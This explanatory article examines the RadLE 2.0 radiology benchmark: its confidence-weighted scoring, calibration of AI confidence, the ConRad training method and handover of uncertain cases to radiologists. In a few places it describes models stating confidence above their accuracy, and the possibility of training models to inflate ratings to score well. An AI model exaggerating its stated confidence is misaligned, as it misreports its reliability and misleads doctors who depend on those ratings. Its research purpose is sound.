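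Penalties for wrong answers can also favor models that answer almost nothing. A 2024 leaderboard on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, scored question-answering systems by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. The RadLE-C rule gives the same score when every answer is at full confidence. The leading entry answered 1.5% of the questions correctly and declined the rest. Three entries that declined every question scored zero and tied for fourth place, above an entry that got 25.1% right and 36.2% wrong, for a score of −0.111.

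The ranking is defensible, since a user who relied on that last entry would have been misled more often than helped. But the leading AIcrowd entry was almost useless. Its score would be equivalent to 30 points out of 2,000 on RadLE-C, where the top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The risk of a nearly useless model outranking others is greater lower down the RadLE-C table, where a model that declined all 200 cases would beat any model with a negative score. Readers can use the lab's separate accuracy index to avoid mistaking such a model for one that reads scans well.

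A new test with penalties may have little influence on how companies build their models. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests is not enough and that the organizers of the dominant benchmarks should change their scoring. While the best-known rankings still reward guessing, a developer can lose more on them by making a model cautious than it gains on a specialist test. RadLE 2.0 partly follows this advice. The lab changed its own benchmark's scoring and made the confidence-weighted index the main measure, but it still publishes an accuracy ranking on which a guess can only help.

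### Whether honest ratings earn the most points

When a rule penalizes errors, a model can score higher by abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. Such a rule does not necessarily reward honest confidence ratings. The Decoder mentions a loss equal to the gain only for high-confidence answers. If the two are also equal at every lower rating, a model can raise its RadLE-C score by exaggerating its confidence.

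If an answer has probability *p* of being right and its rating puts *s* points at stake, the model gains *s* with probability *p* and loses *s* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is *s*(2*p* − 1). This is positive when *p* is above one half, so a larger stake is always better, and negative when *p* is below that, so the best choice is to abstain. The table shows the expected points, assuming the stakes rise in equal steps.

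| Chance of being right | Rated 1 (2.5 points) | Rated 2 (5 points) | Rated 3 (7.5 points) | Rated 4 (10 points) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The middle ratings are not the best choice in any row. A model that is 60% sure should give the same rating as one that is 90% sure, so a doctor who saw a 4 would not know how sure the model was. Unequal steps between ratings would not change this, as long as the gain for a right answer equals the loss for a wrong one at each rating and the top rating has the largest stake.

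The same rule penalizes a radiologist who reports confidence honestly. A reader who is 80% sure can expect to gain 3 points by choosing a rating worth 5, but 6 points by choosing the top rating. The lab has not said whether the panel knew the scoring rule. A radiologist who did not know it would probably have used the middle ratings for findings that were likely but not certain, and scored lower as a result.

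The lab could avoid this by scoring the middle ratings differently, and it may already have done so. For example, one middle rating could earn 8 points for a correct answer and lose only 4 for a wrong one, while the top rating still gains or loses 10. The middle rating would then be the best choice for a model that is between 33% and 75% sure. Above 75%, the top rating would score higher on average, and below 33%, abstaining would be best. This hypothetical scheme has the same maximum of 2,000 points and fits everything The Decoder reports. Nobody outside the lab can tell whether RadLE-C rewards exaggerated confidence until the lab publishes its point values.

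Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. If a model has probability *p* of being right and reports *q*, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The choice of *q* affects only the second term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

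If a model is 60% sure of its answer and reports 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 100% instead, its expected score worsens to 0.40. Under the equal-stakes version of RadLE-C, the same model earns the most points by reporting 100%.

Researchers already use proper scoring rules with radiology models. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) calculates Brier scores on 2,548 chest X-ray cases, taking confidence from the probability the model assigns to its answer rather than asking the model to rate itself. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* uses a proper scoring rule in training. Its method, ConRad, rewards a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the model earns the most by stating its confidence truthfully. The researchers report much better calibration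 and say doctors could use the resulting scores to find statements that need checking.

The logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, only slightly worse than the 0.81 at 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty doubles from about 2.3 to 4.6, and at 100% confidence it is infinite. Under both rules, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, so the choice between them depends on how much worse a near-certain error is than a merely confident one.

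The Brier score could not replace RadLE-C on its own, because it measures only how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is right. A model that gave the same absurd diagnosis in every case with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score. RadLE-C does not have this flaw, since a model needs correct diagnoses to earn points. One solution is to give 1 point for a correct answer and then subtract the Brier score. A model that has probability *p* of being right, and states *p* as its confidence, would then score *p*² points on average. Both accurate confidence and better diagnosis would raise its expected score.

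The flaw in the equal-stakes version may have had little effect on the July 2026 results. Some models gave medium ratings, according to The Decoder, so not all of them were using the strategy that earns the highest score. The risk would grow if developers began to train models to score well on RadLE-C. They could raise a model's score by teaching it to rate an answer as certain whenever it considers the answer more than 50% likely to be correct, which would make its ratings less useful to a doctor.

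### Is 50% the right threshold for medicine?

At full confidence, one wrong diagnosis cancels one correct diagnosis in RadLE-C, so a model should answer even when it is only 51% sure. Few doctors would want a firm diagnosis from a colleague who was barely more likely to be right than wrong. A higher penalty for wrong answers would change the results a great deal. The table rescores the invented models A and B with the penalties for the 75% and 90% targets, multiplied by ten to match the RadLE-C scale.

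| Points lost for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 400 | 720 |
| 30 | 75% | −1,200 | 240 |
| 90 | 90% | −6,000 | −1,200 |

With a 90% threshold, both models do worse than one that abstains on every case. Model B is right in 80% of the cases it answers, which is enough for the two lower thresholds, but to earn points at 90% it would have to abstain on many more cases. Radiologists would have to abstain too. With a loss of 30 points for each error, a reader who answered every case at full confidence and got 75% right would score zero. The panel's 988.7 points would imply about that accuracy for such a reader.

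The lab also has a reason to use a lower threshold. RadLE v1 consisted of difficult cases, and if the new ones are similar, a 90% threshold might leave most models with scores near or below zero, where a cautious model with some skill is hard to distinguish from one that declines every case. A 50% threshold separates the models better, so it is a reasonable choice for ranking them, but a hospital should not adopt it as a rule for when to trust an answer.

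The right threshold depends on what happens after a model declines to answer. If a radiologist can read the scan within the hour, declining does little harm and the threshold should be high. If the patient would otherwise wait for days, a tentative answer may be more useful, provided it comes with an honest statement of doubt. The lab could cover both cases by publishing scores for several penalties, although models might have abstained differently if they had known about a higher penalty.

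A single penalty can't reflect how much harm different errors do. On RadLE v1, GPT-5 diagnosed an inherited kidney disease in a patient with normal kidneys, and in another patient it mistook one injury around the shoulder for another. As The Decoder describes it, RadLE-C would deduct the same number of points for both errors if the model gave them the same confidence rating.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measures harm separately from accuracy. For a set of 200 radiology questions, a radiologist marked in advance which answer options were high-risk, unsafe or contradicted by the evidence. A second radiologist also labelled the options, without seeing the first one's labels. The researchers could then report how often a model chose a dangerous answer as well as how often it was wrong. RadLE v1 asked for a diagnosis without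 listing options, and if RadLE 2.0 does the same, radiologists would have to judge the harm of each wrong answer after the models had given it. The lab's announced error taxonomy would be a natural place to do this.

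## Why models are wrong with full confidence

A model is overconfident when its average stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 100 diagnoses with an average confidence of 90% and 60 of them are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The calculation excludes cases where the model answers "I don't know".

A model can be inaccurate without being overconfident. If a model gets 30% of its diagnoses right and states 30% confidence in them, a doctor can tell from its ratings not to rely on it. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence is overconfident, though only by nine percentage points.

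Overconfidence also differs from inconsistency between runs. For example, the spread between Gemini 3 Pro's three runs on RadLE v1 shows how much chance affects a score. It does not measure confidence, because a model can name the same wrong disease in every run and report either high or low confidence in it.

A confident tone can also mislead readers, but it is not a measure of the model's confidence. MIT IMES quotes a researcher who notes that language models often use words such as "certainly", which does not encourage people to check the answer. Whether "certainly" is overconfident depends on the percentage it stands for, and a model that uses the word in every answer might still give a low percentage when a user asks for one.

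### How researchers measure the gap

The table applies the calibration check to an invented model that gave 100 diagnoses, grouped by the confidence it stated.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group. If group *b* holds *n_b* of the *n* answers, the formula is ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) × |share right − stated confidence|. For the invented model this is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30, or 23 points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model also has a positive error. Here every group is overconfident, so the error equals the average confidence of 76% minus the accuracy of 53%.

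Confidence ratings can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If the invented model had stated 53% for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but a doctor could not have used the ratings to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Uninformative ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. The invented model scores 0.58.

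Calculating an expected calibration error (ECE) from the ratings in RadLE 2.0 requires choosing how to convert them to percentages, because a rating of 3 could mean 75% or merely "fairly sure".

### The response profiles in RadLE 2.0

RadLE v1 could not test for overconfidence because its prompt forbade any statement of uncertainty. The lab's response profiles for RadLE 2.0 show overconfidence in the leading commercial models and in the open-weight and medical models that attempted nearly every case. The Decoder describes the pattern only in words. The counts behind the bars, the number of cases the radiologists declined, and the distribution of their ratings are unpublished.

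Suvrankar Datta, the head of the lab, told the medical broadcaster ReachMD in August 2026 that the lab adds each rating to the score if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. A reader who got all 200 cases right and rated every answer 4 would score 800 points, so the published maximum of 2,000 implies that each step of the scale is worth 2.5 points. Because the steps are equal, a model scores highest by rating 4 every answer it is more than 50% sure of. A rating of 0, which Datta describes as the rating for a guess, loses no points when the guess is wrong.

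The scoring rule could explain some of the high ratings if the prompt disclosed it to the models. But it would not explain a high rating for a diagnosis that is more likely wrong than right, because such an answer loses points on average at every rating above 0. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and chose ratings to maximize its score would still be right in more than half of the answers it rated 4.

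The research team found that several models would have scored much better by abstaining more often. If a model withdraws a group of answers that share the rating *r*, of which *k* were right and *w* wrong, its score changes by 2.5*r*(*w* − *k*), so it gains only if more of those answers were wrong than right. For example, a hypothetical model that rates all 200 answers 3 and gets 60 right scores −600, but would have scored zero by declining every case.

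The finding is most plausible for the open-weight and medical models. If they were wrong more often than right across nearly the whole test, even abstaining at random would have raised their scores.

The totals on RadLE-C don't show who was better calibrated, because a panel could reach the same total by diagnosing well or by giving its wrong answers low confidence ratings. This is why the unpublished counts matter.

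### The same pattern in other tests

Researchers have found that smaller models are overconfident on easier material. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of general-purpose models, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, on three collections of questions about medical images. Average confidence was higher than accuracy in every condition, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

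*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three other tests. SLAKE consists of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, GMAI-MMBench also covers fields such as dermatology and surgery, and PATH-VQA uses images of tissue samples. In one of the paper's methods, the model rated each of its answers from 0 to 100 after giving it.

| Collection | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
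|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 61% | 30 points | 0.63 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 47% | 39 points | 0.56 |
| PATH-VQA | 40% | 47 points | 0.57 |

If the models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, or about 91%, 86% and 86% from the easiest collection to the hardest. Accuracy fell by 21 points over that range but confidence fell by only about five, which is the main reason the models were more overconfident on the harder questions.

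An experiment with brain scans shows this more directly. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether single MRI slices showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. The 3,888 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers. The table shows results for four of the models, with accuracy on patients calculated from the published rates of detected lesions and correctly cleared slices.

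| Model | Right, healthy volunteers | Right, glioma patients | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 96% | 48% | 88–90% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 73% | 54% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 64% | 92–94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (reasoning) | 69% | 66% | 95–96% |

InternVL2.5-8B stated almost the same confidence for both groups, but it was slightly underconfident on the volunteers and overconfident by about 40 points on the patients. Overconfidence therefore depends on the cases as well as the model. Almost any model with steady, high confidence will look overconfident on a test of hard cases, such as RadLE, and the same model can look underconfident on easy ones.

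Tumour size also made little difference to confidence. The models detected between 3% and 46% of the smallest lesions, which measured 0.25 to 1 square centimetre. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate nearly doubled from the smallest lesions to the largest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% to 96%. A doctor relying on the stated confidence would have had almost no warning about the lesions the model was most likely to miss.

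Some answers that counted as wrong in this experiment may have been reasonable. The labels come from outlines that annotators drew using several types of scan, and a lesion may be invisible on the one slice a model received. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with large lesions and with healthy-looking slices far from any outline. The models did somewhat better, but the researchers still could not use stated confidence to isolate a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less.

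Commercial models have had less testing of this kind. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. Gemini 3 Pro got 74% right, more than the median of 59% among the site's users, who are mostly radiologists and trainees. For GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, the stated confidence had no statistically significant relation to whether the answer was right. This test was much easier than RadLE 2.0, since the models received a short history and up to five images for each case and chose from a list of answers.

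A model's confidence is more informative when the problem is presented as text. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open language models on the mostly text-based examination that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training, and found an AUROC of about 0.80. *Adapt or Calibrate?* reports values between 0.56 and 0.63 for images. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it fits the earlier evidence that models know a good deal of medicine but have trouble extracting findings from scans.

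Human readers are also overconfident on hard images. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026), a Hebrew-language article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, the professionals' accuracy fell to about 37%, while their confidence stayed near 80%. That gap of more than 40 points is as large as most of the gaps above. The radiologists in RadLE 2.0 may therefore have made confident errors too, and their lead on RadLE-C does not prove that they were well calibrated.

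### Does the model have doubts that it does not report?

In the ReachMD interview, Datta says that the models "very confidently lie to you". A lie would require the model's internal confidence to be lower than the confidence it states. Researchers can partly check this in open-weight models. These models assign a probability to each word they produce, and those probabilities contain information about uncertainty that the user never sees.

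The internal signals are slightly better than the stated number. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, a measure of how widely the models spread their probabilities over possible next words had an AUROC of 0.66 on SLAKE, 0.63 on GMAI-MMBench and 0.65 on PATH-VQA, compared with 0.63, 0.56 and 0.57 for the stated ratings. The difference was larger in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, where the medical model MedGemma-4B wrote reports on chest X-rays. Its stated confidence had a correlation of 0.14 with report quality, compared with 0.34 for the average probability of its words.

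The model's stated confidence therefore leaves out some of its uncertainty. But if the model had detected its errors internally, these internal signals would separate right answers from wrong ones far better than they do. Much of the time, the model seems to misread the image with little internal sign of doubt, so "lie" is a poor description.

In the brain-scan experiment, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that stated confidence depended mostly on which answer the model gave. When Gemma-4-12B said there was an abnormality, its confidence averaged 96.9% for correct detections and 97.0% for false alarms. When it said there was none, its confidence averaged 90.5% for both right and wrong answers.

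This can make confidence look informative when it is not. The covariance between confidence and correctness, which measures how far the two rise together, is the sum of two parts. The first comes from differences between "yes" and "no" answers and equals *q*(1 − *q*) × (*c*_yes − *c*_no) × (*a*_yes − *a*_no), where *q* is the share of "yes" answers, *c* is the average confidence in each answer and *a* is the share of each that is correct. The second comes from variation among answers of the same kind. Only the second part could show that the model's confidence is higher when its "yes" answers are correct than when they are wrong.

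For the glioma patients, 83% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were right, compared with 44% of its "no" answers. The model was more confident when it answered "yes", so confidence and correctness rose together. For the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right. The same tendency therefore produced a correlation of −0.82 between confidence and correctness, and higher confidence was a strong sign of an error. The correlation changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, although for a few it was close to zero.

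### What training contributes

Developers may be making models overconfident through the way they refine them after initial training. Benchmarks that reward guessing could contribute, as could human raters if they prefer assured answers. The Decoder reports some circumstantial evidence. Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1, which leads the RadLE 2.0 handover index, mainly because the model refuses to answer more often. Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but hallucinates more, because it gives wrong answers with greater confidence. Companies can evidently raise or lower a model's hallucination rate, but neither example isolates the training step responsible.

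Refinement does not always damage calibration, however. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite earlier work on text models tuned with human feedback, in which the models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their word probabilities. Refinement may even teach a model to state its confidence sensibly in some subjects.

Medical training has no consistent effect on overconfidence. In the brain-scan experiment, MedGemma-4B was somewhat more accurate than Gemma-3-4B, the general model Google built it from, but it also stated higher confidence, 95% against 87–89%. On the Spanish examination, medical tuning helped only by lowering confidence overall, and accuracy fell somewhat. Tuning did not make the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong. A hospital that buys a medical model cannot assume that the developer has dealt with overconfidence.

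The clearest evidence that training matters comes from the ConRad method, described below. It retrained only the part of the output that states confidence and reduced the calibration error by more than 80%, while the quality of the reports stayed about the same. Much of the overconfidence can therefore be corrected without making the model better at reading images, although this result does not establish what caused the overconfidence.

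### Images unlike the training data

Datta's explanation starts with the training images. He told ReachMD that models do well on conditions that are common in their data but miss rare ones, such as a small nodule at the base of the lung. He also said that models trained on scans from North India often miss obvious fluid around the lungs in scans from South India. Many of RadLE's difficult cases would fall into such gaps in the training data. Datta gave no figures for these observations in the interview. They explain why a model makes errors, but not why it is confident in them, which also requires that the model fail to detect that the image is unfamiliar.

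Several experiments suggest that this failure is common. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* asked eight AI systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then replaced the images. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. Three multimodal models did use the images, but they kept roughly half of their initially correct answers when the researchers substituted an X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct.

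The researchers also blacked out the area that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 18% and 34% of the three models' correct answers. The models had been no more confident in these answers, which depended on the marked area, than in the ones that stayed the same, so a doctor could not have used the confidence rating to tell whether a diagnosis came from the disease visible in the scan.

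Models differ in whether they reject a grossly unsuitable image. When a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 questions, usually on the grounds that the image showed no chest. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of its correct answers when given the cat or random noise. Rejecting a cat photograph is far easier than recognizing that a chest X-ray shows an unusual disease, so Gemma's refusals are weak evidence that it would have expressed uncertainty on a RadLE case.

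Calibration does not always get worse when the data changes. ConRad's base model had a calibration error of 64 points on X-rays from one large collection and 31 points on another. Unfamiliar images do not fully explain poor calibration, because the stated confidence ratings in most of these studies are poor on familiar images too.

### Training a model to state lower confidence

A group based at the Technical University of Munich introduced ConRad in March 2026. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn higher rewards. The researchers applied it to a compressed version of MedGemma-4B. For each patient, the model writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a number *p* between 0 and 1.

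An automated metric called GREEN then compares the report with the one a radiologist wrote. It uses a language model to count matched findings and significant errors, and gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. The reward is proportional to *s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's stated confidence. For a report that scores 0.3, this expression is −0.61 if the stated confidence is 30% and −1.64 if it is 90%. Training generates several outputs for the same patient and shifts the model towards those with higher rewards. It adjusts only the confidence, so the model cannot increase its reward by learning to write different reports.

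After training on 3,000 examples, the researchers compared ConRad with other ways of obtaining a confidence score.

| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Correlation with report quality |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked without extra training | 64 points | 0.14 |
| Agreement among several reports | 44 points | 0.33 |
| Supervised training on quality scores | 21 points | 0.16 |
| Separate classifier reading internal states | 12 points | 0.37 |
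| ConRad | 11 points | 0.43 |

The untrained model's reports had an average quality score of 0.26, so a calibration error of 64 points implies that it stated about 90% confidence. Most of ConRad's improvement in calibration error could come from learning only that its reports are usually poor. A model that stated 25% every time would have had an even lower error. The rise in correlation from 0.14 to 0.43 is the more valuable result, because a constant rating would have a correlation of zero.

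ConRad is weaker at rating single sentences, although those ratings would be the most useful to a doctor checking a report. It lowers the calibration error from 44 to 24 points and raises the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63. Of 6,317 sentences, the trained model gave 53 the top confidence of 10, and the radiologists' reports supported 64% of those, so about a third of its most confident statements were still unsupported. The untrained model gave 1,379 sentences a 10, and the reports supported 45% of them.

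Three clinical raters also judged every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale. ConRad's confidence correlated at 0.27 with their average rating of a report, compared with 0.07 for the untrained model. On a stricter test, which a report passed only if most of the raters accepted each of its sentences, ConRad's AUROC was 0.61 and the untrained model's was 0.49. The untrained model's calibration error of 84 points on this test implies that no more than about eight of its 50 reports passed, so the AUROC figures are very imprecise. The check shows little more than that the improvement is not purely a product of the automated metric.

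ConRad requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital cannot apply it to a commercial chatbot. Training also requires thousands of scans with reference reports. Simply asking the model to add a confidence rating slightly lowered the average quality score of its reports, from 0.28 to between 0.25 and 0.26. On a second collection of chest X-rays not used in training, ConRad reduced the calibration error from 31 to 3 points, but nobody has shown that it would work on CT or MRI, or on diagnoses as rare as those in RadLE.

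### Asking the same question twenty times

Another remedy needs no access to the model's internals. The user submits the same case repeatedly and measures confidence by how often the answers agree. A diagnosis that the model gives in 18 of 20 runs is probably more reliable than one it gives in 8.

Han and colleagues scored each answer by multiplying the share of runs that chose it by the average confidence stated in those runs. For example, if 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48%. If the other eight choose B with an average confidence of 90%, B scores 36%, so the model's answer is A with a confidence of 48%. This score was the only measure with a statistically significant relation to correctness in all four models. Its AUROC was 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.92, and 0.77 for GPT-5. The calibration error was about 10 points for GPT-5,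 12 for Gemini 3 Pro and 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Part of the improvement in calibration is automatic. The combined score multiplies the average stated confidence by the share of runs that agree, so it lowers the rating whenever the runs disagree. The AUROC is better evidence, because lowering all confidence ratings uniformly would not change it.

Running a model 20 times takes 20 times the computation, and the reasoning models in this study were already slower and more expensive than the others. With free-text diagnoses, unlike multiple-choice answers, someone also has to decide whether "small bowel intussusception" and "ileal intussusception" are the same answer. The method also cannot detect an error that the model repeats. A model that overlooks the same hernia in all 20 runs would appear completely certain of whatever it diagnosed instead. In the ConRad comparison, using agreement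 among several reports to measure confidence still left a calibration error of 44 points.

### Correcting the numbers with local cases

A hospital can also correct a model's confidence ratings without changing the model. It runs the model on cases with known diagnoses, groups the answers by confidence rating and records the share of correct answers in each group. When the model later outputs a rating of 90%, the software displays the recorded share for that group instead. For the invented model in the first table, 90% would become 60%, 70% would become 50% and 50% would become 40%.

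The correction removes the average overconfidence but does not help separate correct answers from wrong ones. Answers that had the same confidence rating still share one afterwards, and the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. In the brain-scan experiment, no cut-off on stated confidence selected a set of answers about glioma patients with an error rate of 5% or less, and as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out, a correction that preserves the ranking cannot change that. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* addressed the problem by adding an estimate of whether the answer contained a hallucination. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that this improved both discrimination and calibration, while ordinary recalibration improved only calibration.

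Correcting a model's confidence ratings reliably also takes many cases. If 40 answers share a rating and 24 of them are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy at that rating runs from about 45% to 75%. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases for five ratings, an average of 40 per rating, so even its published counts would give only a rough correction for each model.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* measured how much a hospital could gain from more labelled cases. The researchers looked for the largest share of answers that someone could accept with a statistical guarantee that no more than 20% were wrong. With 1,000 labelled questions from SLAKE, the best ready-made confidence score allowed them to accept 11% of the five models' answers. When they used half the questions to train a classifier on the models' internal states and the other half to set the cut-off, the share rose to 38%. With only 500 questions,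 splitting them could lower the share. For one strong model, they could accept 49% of answers when they only set a cut-off, but 5% when they also trained a classifier. No method could guarantee an error rate of 5% or less.

Simpler ways of choosing a cut-off were less safe. The researchers also chose cut-offs that had kept errors below 20% on the labelled questions but lacked the statistical guarantee. On new questions, 14 of 36 such cut-offs let errors exceed 20%. A fixed cut-off of 80% confidence, which needs no labels, did so in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

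All of these corrections assume that future patients resemble those in the labelled set. If a hospital had corrected InternVL2.5-8B's confidence using the healthy volunteers, the displayed confidence would have risen from about 90% to 96%. The model would then also have shown 96% for glioma patients, although it was right about them less than half the time.

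## When a model should hand a case to a human

A hospital can set a confidence threshold, let the model answer the cases that meet it, and pass the rest to a radiologist. With the confidence ratings in RadLE 2.0, for example, it could keep only the diagnoses rated 4. The models in RadLE 2.0 could also decline a case themselves by answering "I don't know".

### Trading coverage against errors

The threshold determines coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers itself, and the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate if the model's more confident answers are more likely to be right. Researchers call this approach selective prediction and plot the error rate at each level of coverage as a risk–coverage curve.

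The engineer C. K. Chow described the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject any they were unsure of. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that a machine makes the fewest errors for any given share of rejected cases if it answers only when its probability of being right is above a threshold. If one error is as bad as *k* rejections, the threshold should be 1 − 1/*k*, which is 75% for *k* = 4 and 90% for *k* = 10.

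The invented model from the scoring discussion illustrates the curve. As model A, it answers all 200 cases and gets 80 wrong, and as model B, it abstains on the 80 cases where its confidence is lowest. The table adds two other thresholds.

| Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (model A) | 100% | 80 | 40% | 0 |
| 160 | 80% | 48 | 30% | 40 |
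| 120 (model B) | 60% | 24 | 20% | 80 |
| 40 | 20% | 2 | 5% | 160 |

The average error rate can make a low threshold look better than it is. Going from 120 answers to 160 raises the average error rate from 20% to 30%, but 24 of the 40 extra answers are wrong, so the model is more likely to mislead than to help on the added cases. A hospital choosing a threshold should look at the error rate for answers just above it as well as the average.

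For model C, which abstains at random, the curve is flat. Its error rate stays at about 40% however many cases it hands over.

### The work and the errors that remain

Model B leaves the radiologist 80 cases to read instead of 200. Model A would have got 56 of those 80 wrong, so the handover catches 70% of its errors. The model would have diagnosed the other 24 correctly, so having the radiologist read them gains nothing. The 120 answers the model keeps still include 24 wrong diagnoses.

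The total number of errors also depends on the radiologist's accuracy. The next table assumes the radiologist is right 75% of the time, including on the cases the model hands over.

| Arrangement | Cases the radiologist reads | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 0 | 80 |
| Model C and radiologist | 80 | 68 |
| Model B and radiologist | 80 | 44 |
| Radiologist alone | 200 | 50 |

Model B and the radiologist together make fewer errors than either alone, and the radiologist reads 60% fewer cases. But the assumption is optimistic, since the cases a model finds hard may be hard for people too. If the radiologist gets only 60% of the handed-over cases right, the total rises to 56 errors, and the hospital would do better to have the radiologist read every case.

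The break-even point is 67.5%, because a radiologist who is right on 75% of all cases and 67.5% of the handed-over cases must be right on 80% of the other 120, the same rate as model B. A handover system therefore makes fewer errors than a radiologist working alone only if the model is more accurate than the radiologist on the cases it keeps. If the model is less accurate, the system may still be worth having because it saves the hospital time, but it won't improve diagnosis.

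*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that human errors often come from fatigue, distraction or a failure to see something, while AI errors often come from unfamiliar data or missing context. These errors overlap only in part, so a well-designed division of work could let people and models compensate for each other's mistakes. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Eric Topol, a physician-scientist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, argue that AI systems and radiologists should have clearly separate roles because attempts to make AI an assistant to the radiologist have so far fallen short. One way to separate the roles is for the model to hand over cases when its confidence is low, which depends on the model correctly identifying the cases it can handle.

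Chow's rule can take the radiologist's accuracy into account. Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1 and using the radiologist's time carries a penalty of *c*. The model has probability *p* of being right about a case, and the radiologist has probability *h*. If the model answers, the expected penalty is 1 − *p*. If it hands the case over, the expected penalty is *c* + 1 − *h*. The model should therefore hand the case over when *p* is less than *h* − *c*. If *h* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.05, the threshold is 0.70.

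The formula gives an odd result when a scan is hard for both the radiologist and the model. If the radiologist has a 40% chance of being right and the model has a 50% chance, the model keeps the case under the formula. Few doctors would accept that, with good reason. The formula understates the value of handover because it assumes the radiologist only gives a second opinion on the same image, when they can also ask for another scan or a biopsy.

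### How RadLE-H measures handover

RadLE-H, the lab's handover index, combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how successfully it hands uncertain cases to a specialist. Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first, but The Decoder's text gives no scores, and the index's formula and weights are unpublished.

"Successful handover" could mean at least two things: the share of a model's potential errors that it hands over, or the share of its handovers that prevent an error. For model B, both happen to be 70%. A model that handed over all 200 cases, 80 of which it would have got wrong, would score 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second. To calculate either one, the lab needs to know what the model would have answered, which a bare "I don't know" doesn't show. The lab may instead have counted answers with low ratings as handovers.

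The choice of formula could easily change the ranking. The table uses the first meaning and takes a plain average of the three parts.

| Invented model | Answers that are right | Coverage | Errors handed over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0% | 53% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 40% | 53% |
| Hands over everything | no answers | 0% | 100% | 33% or 67% |

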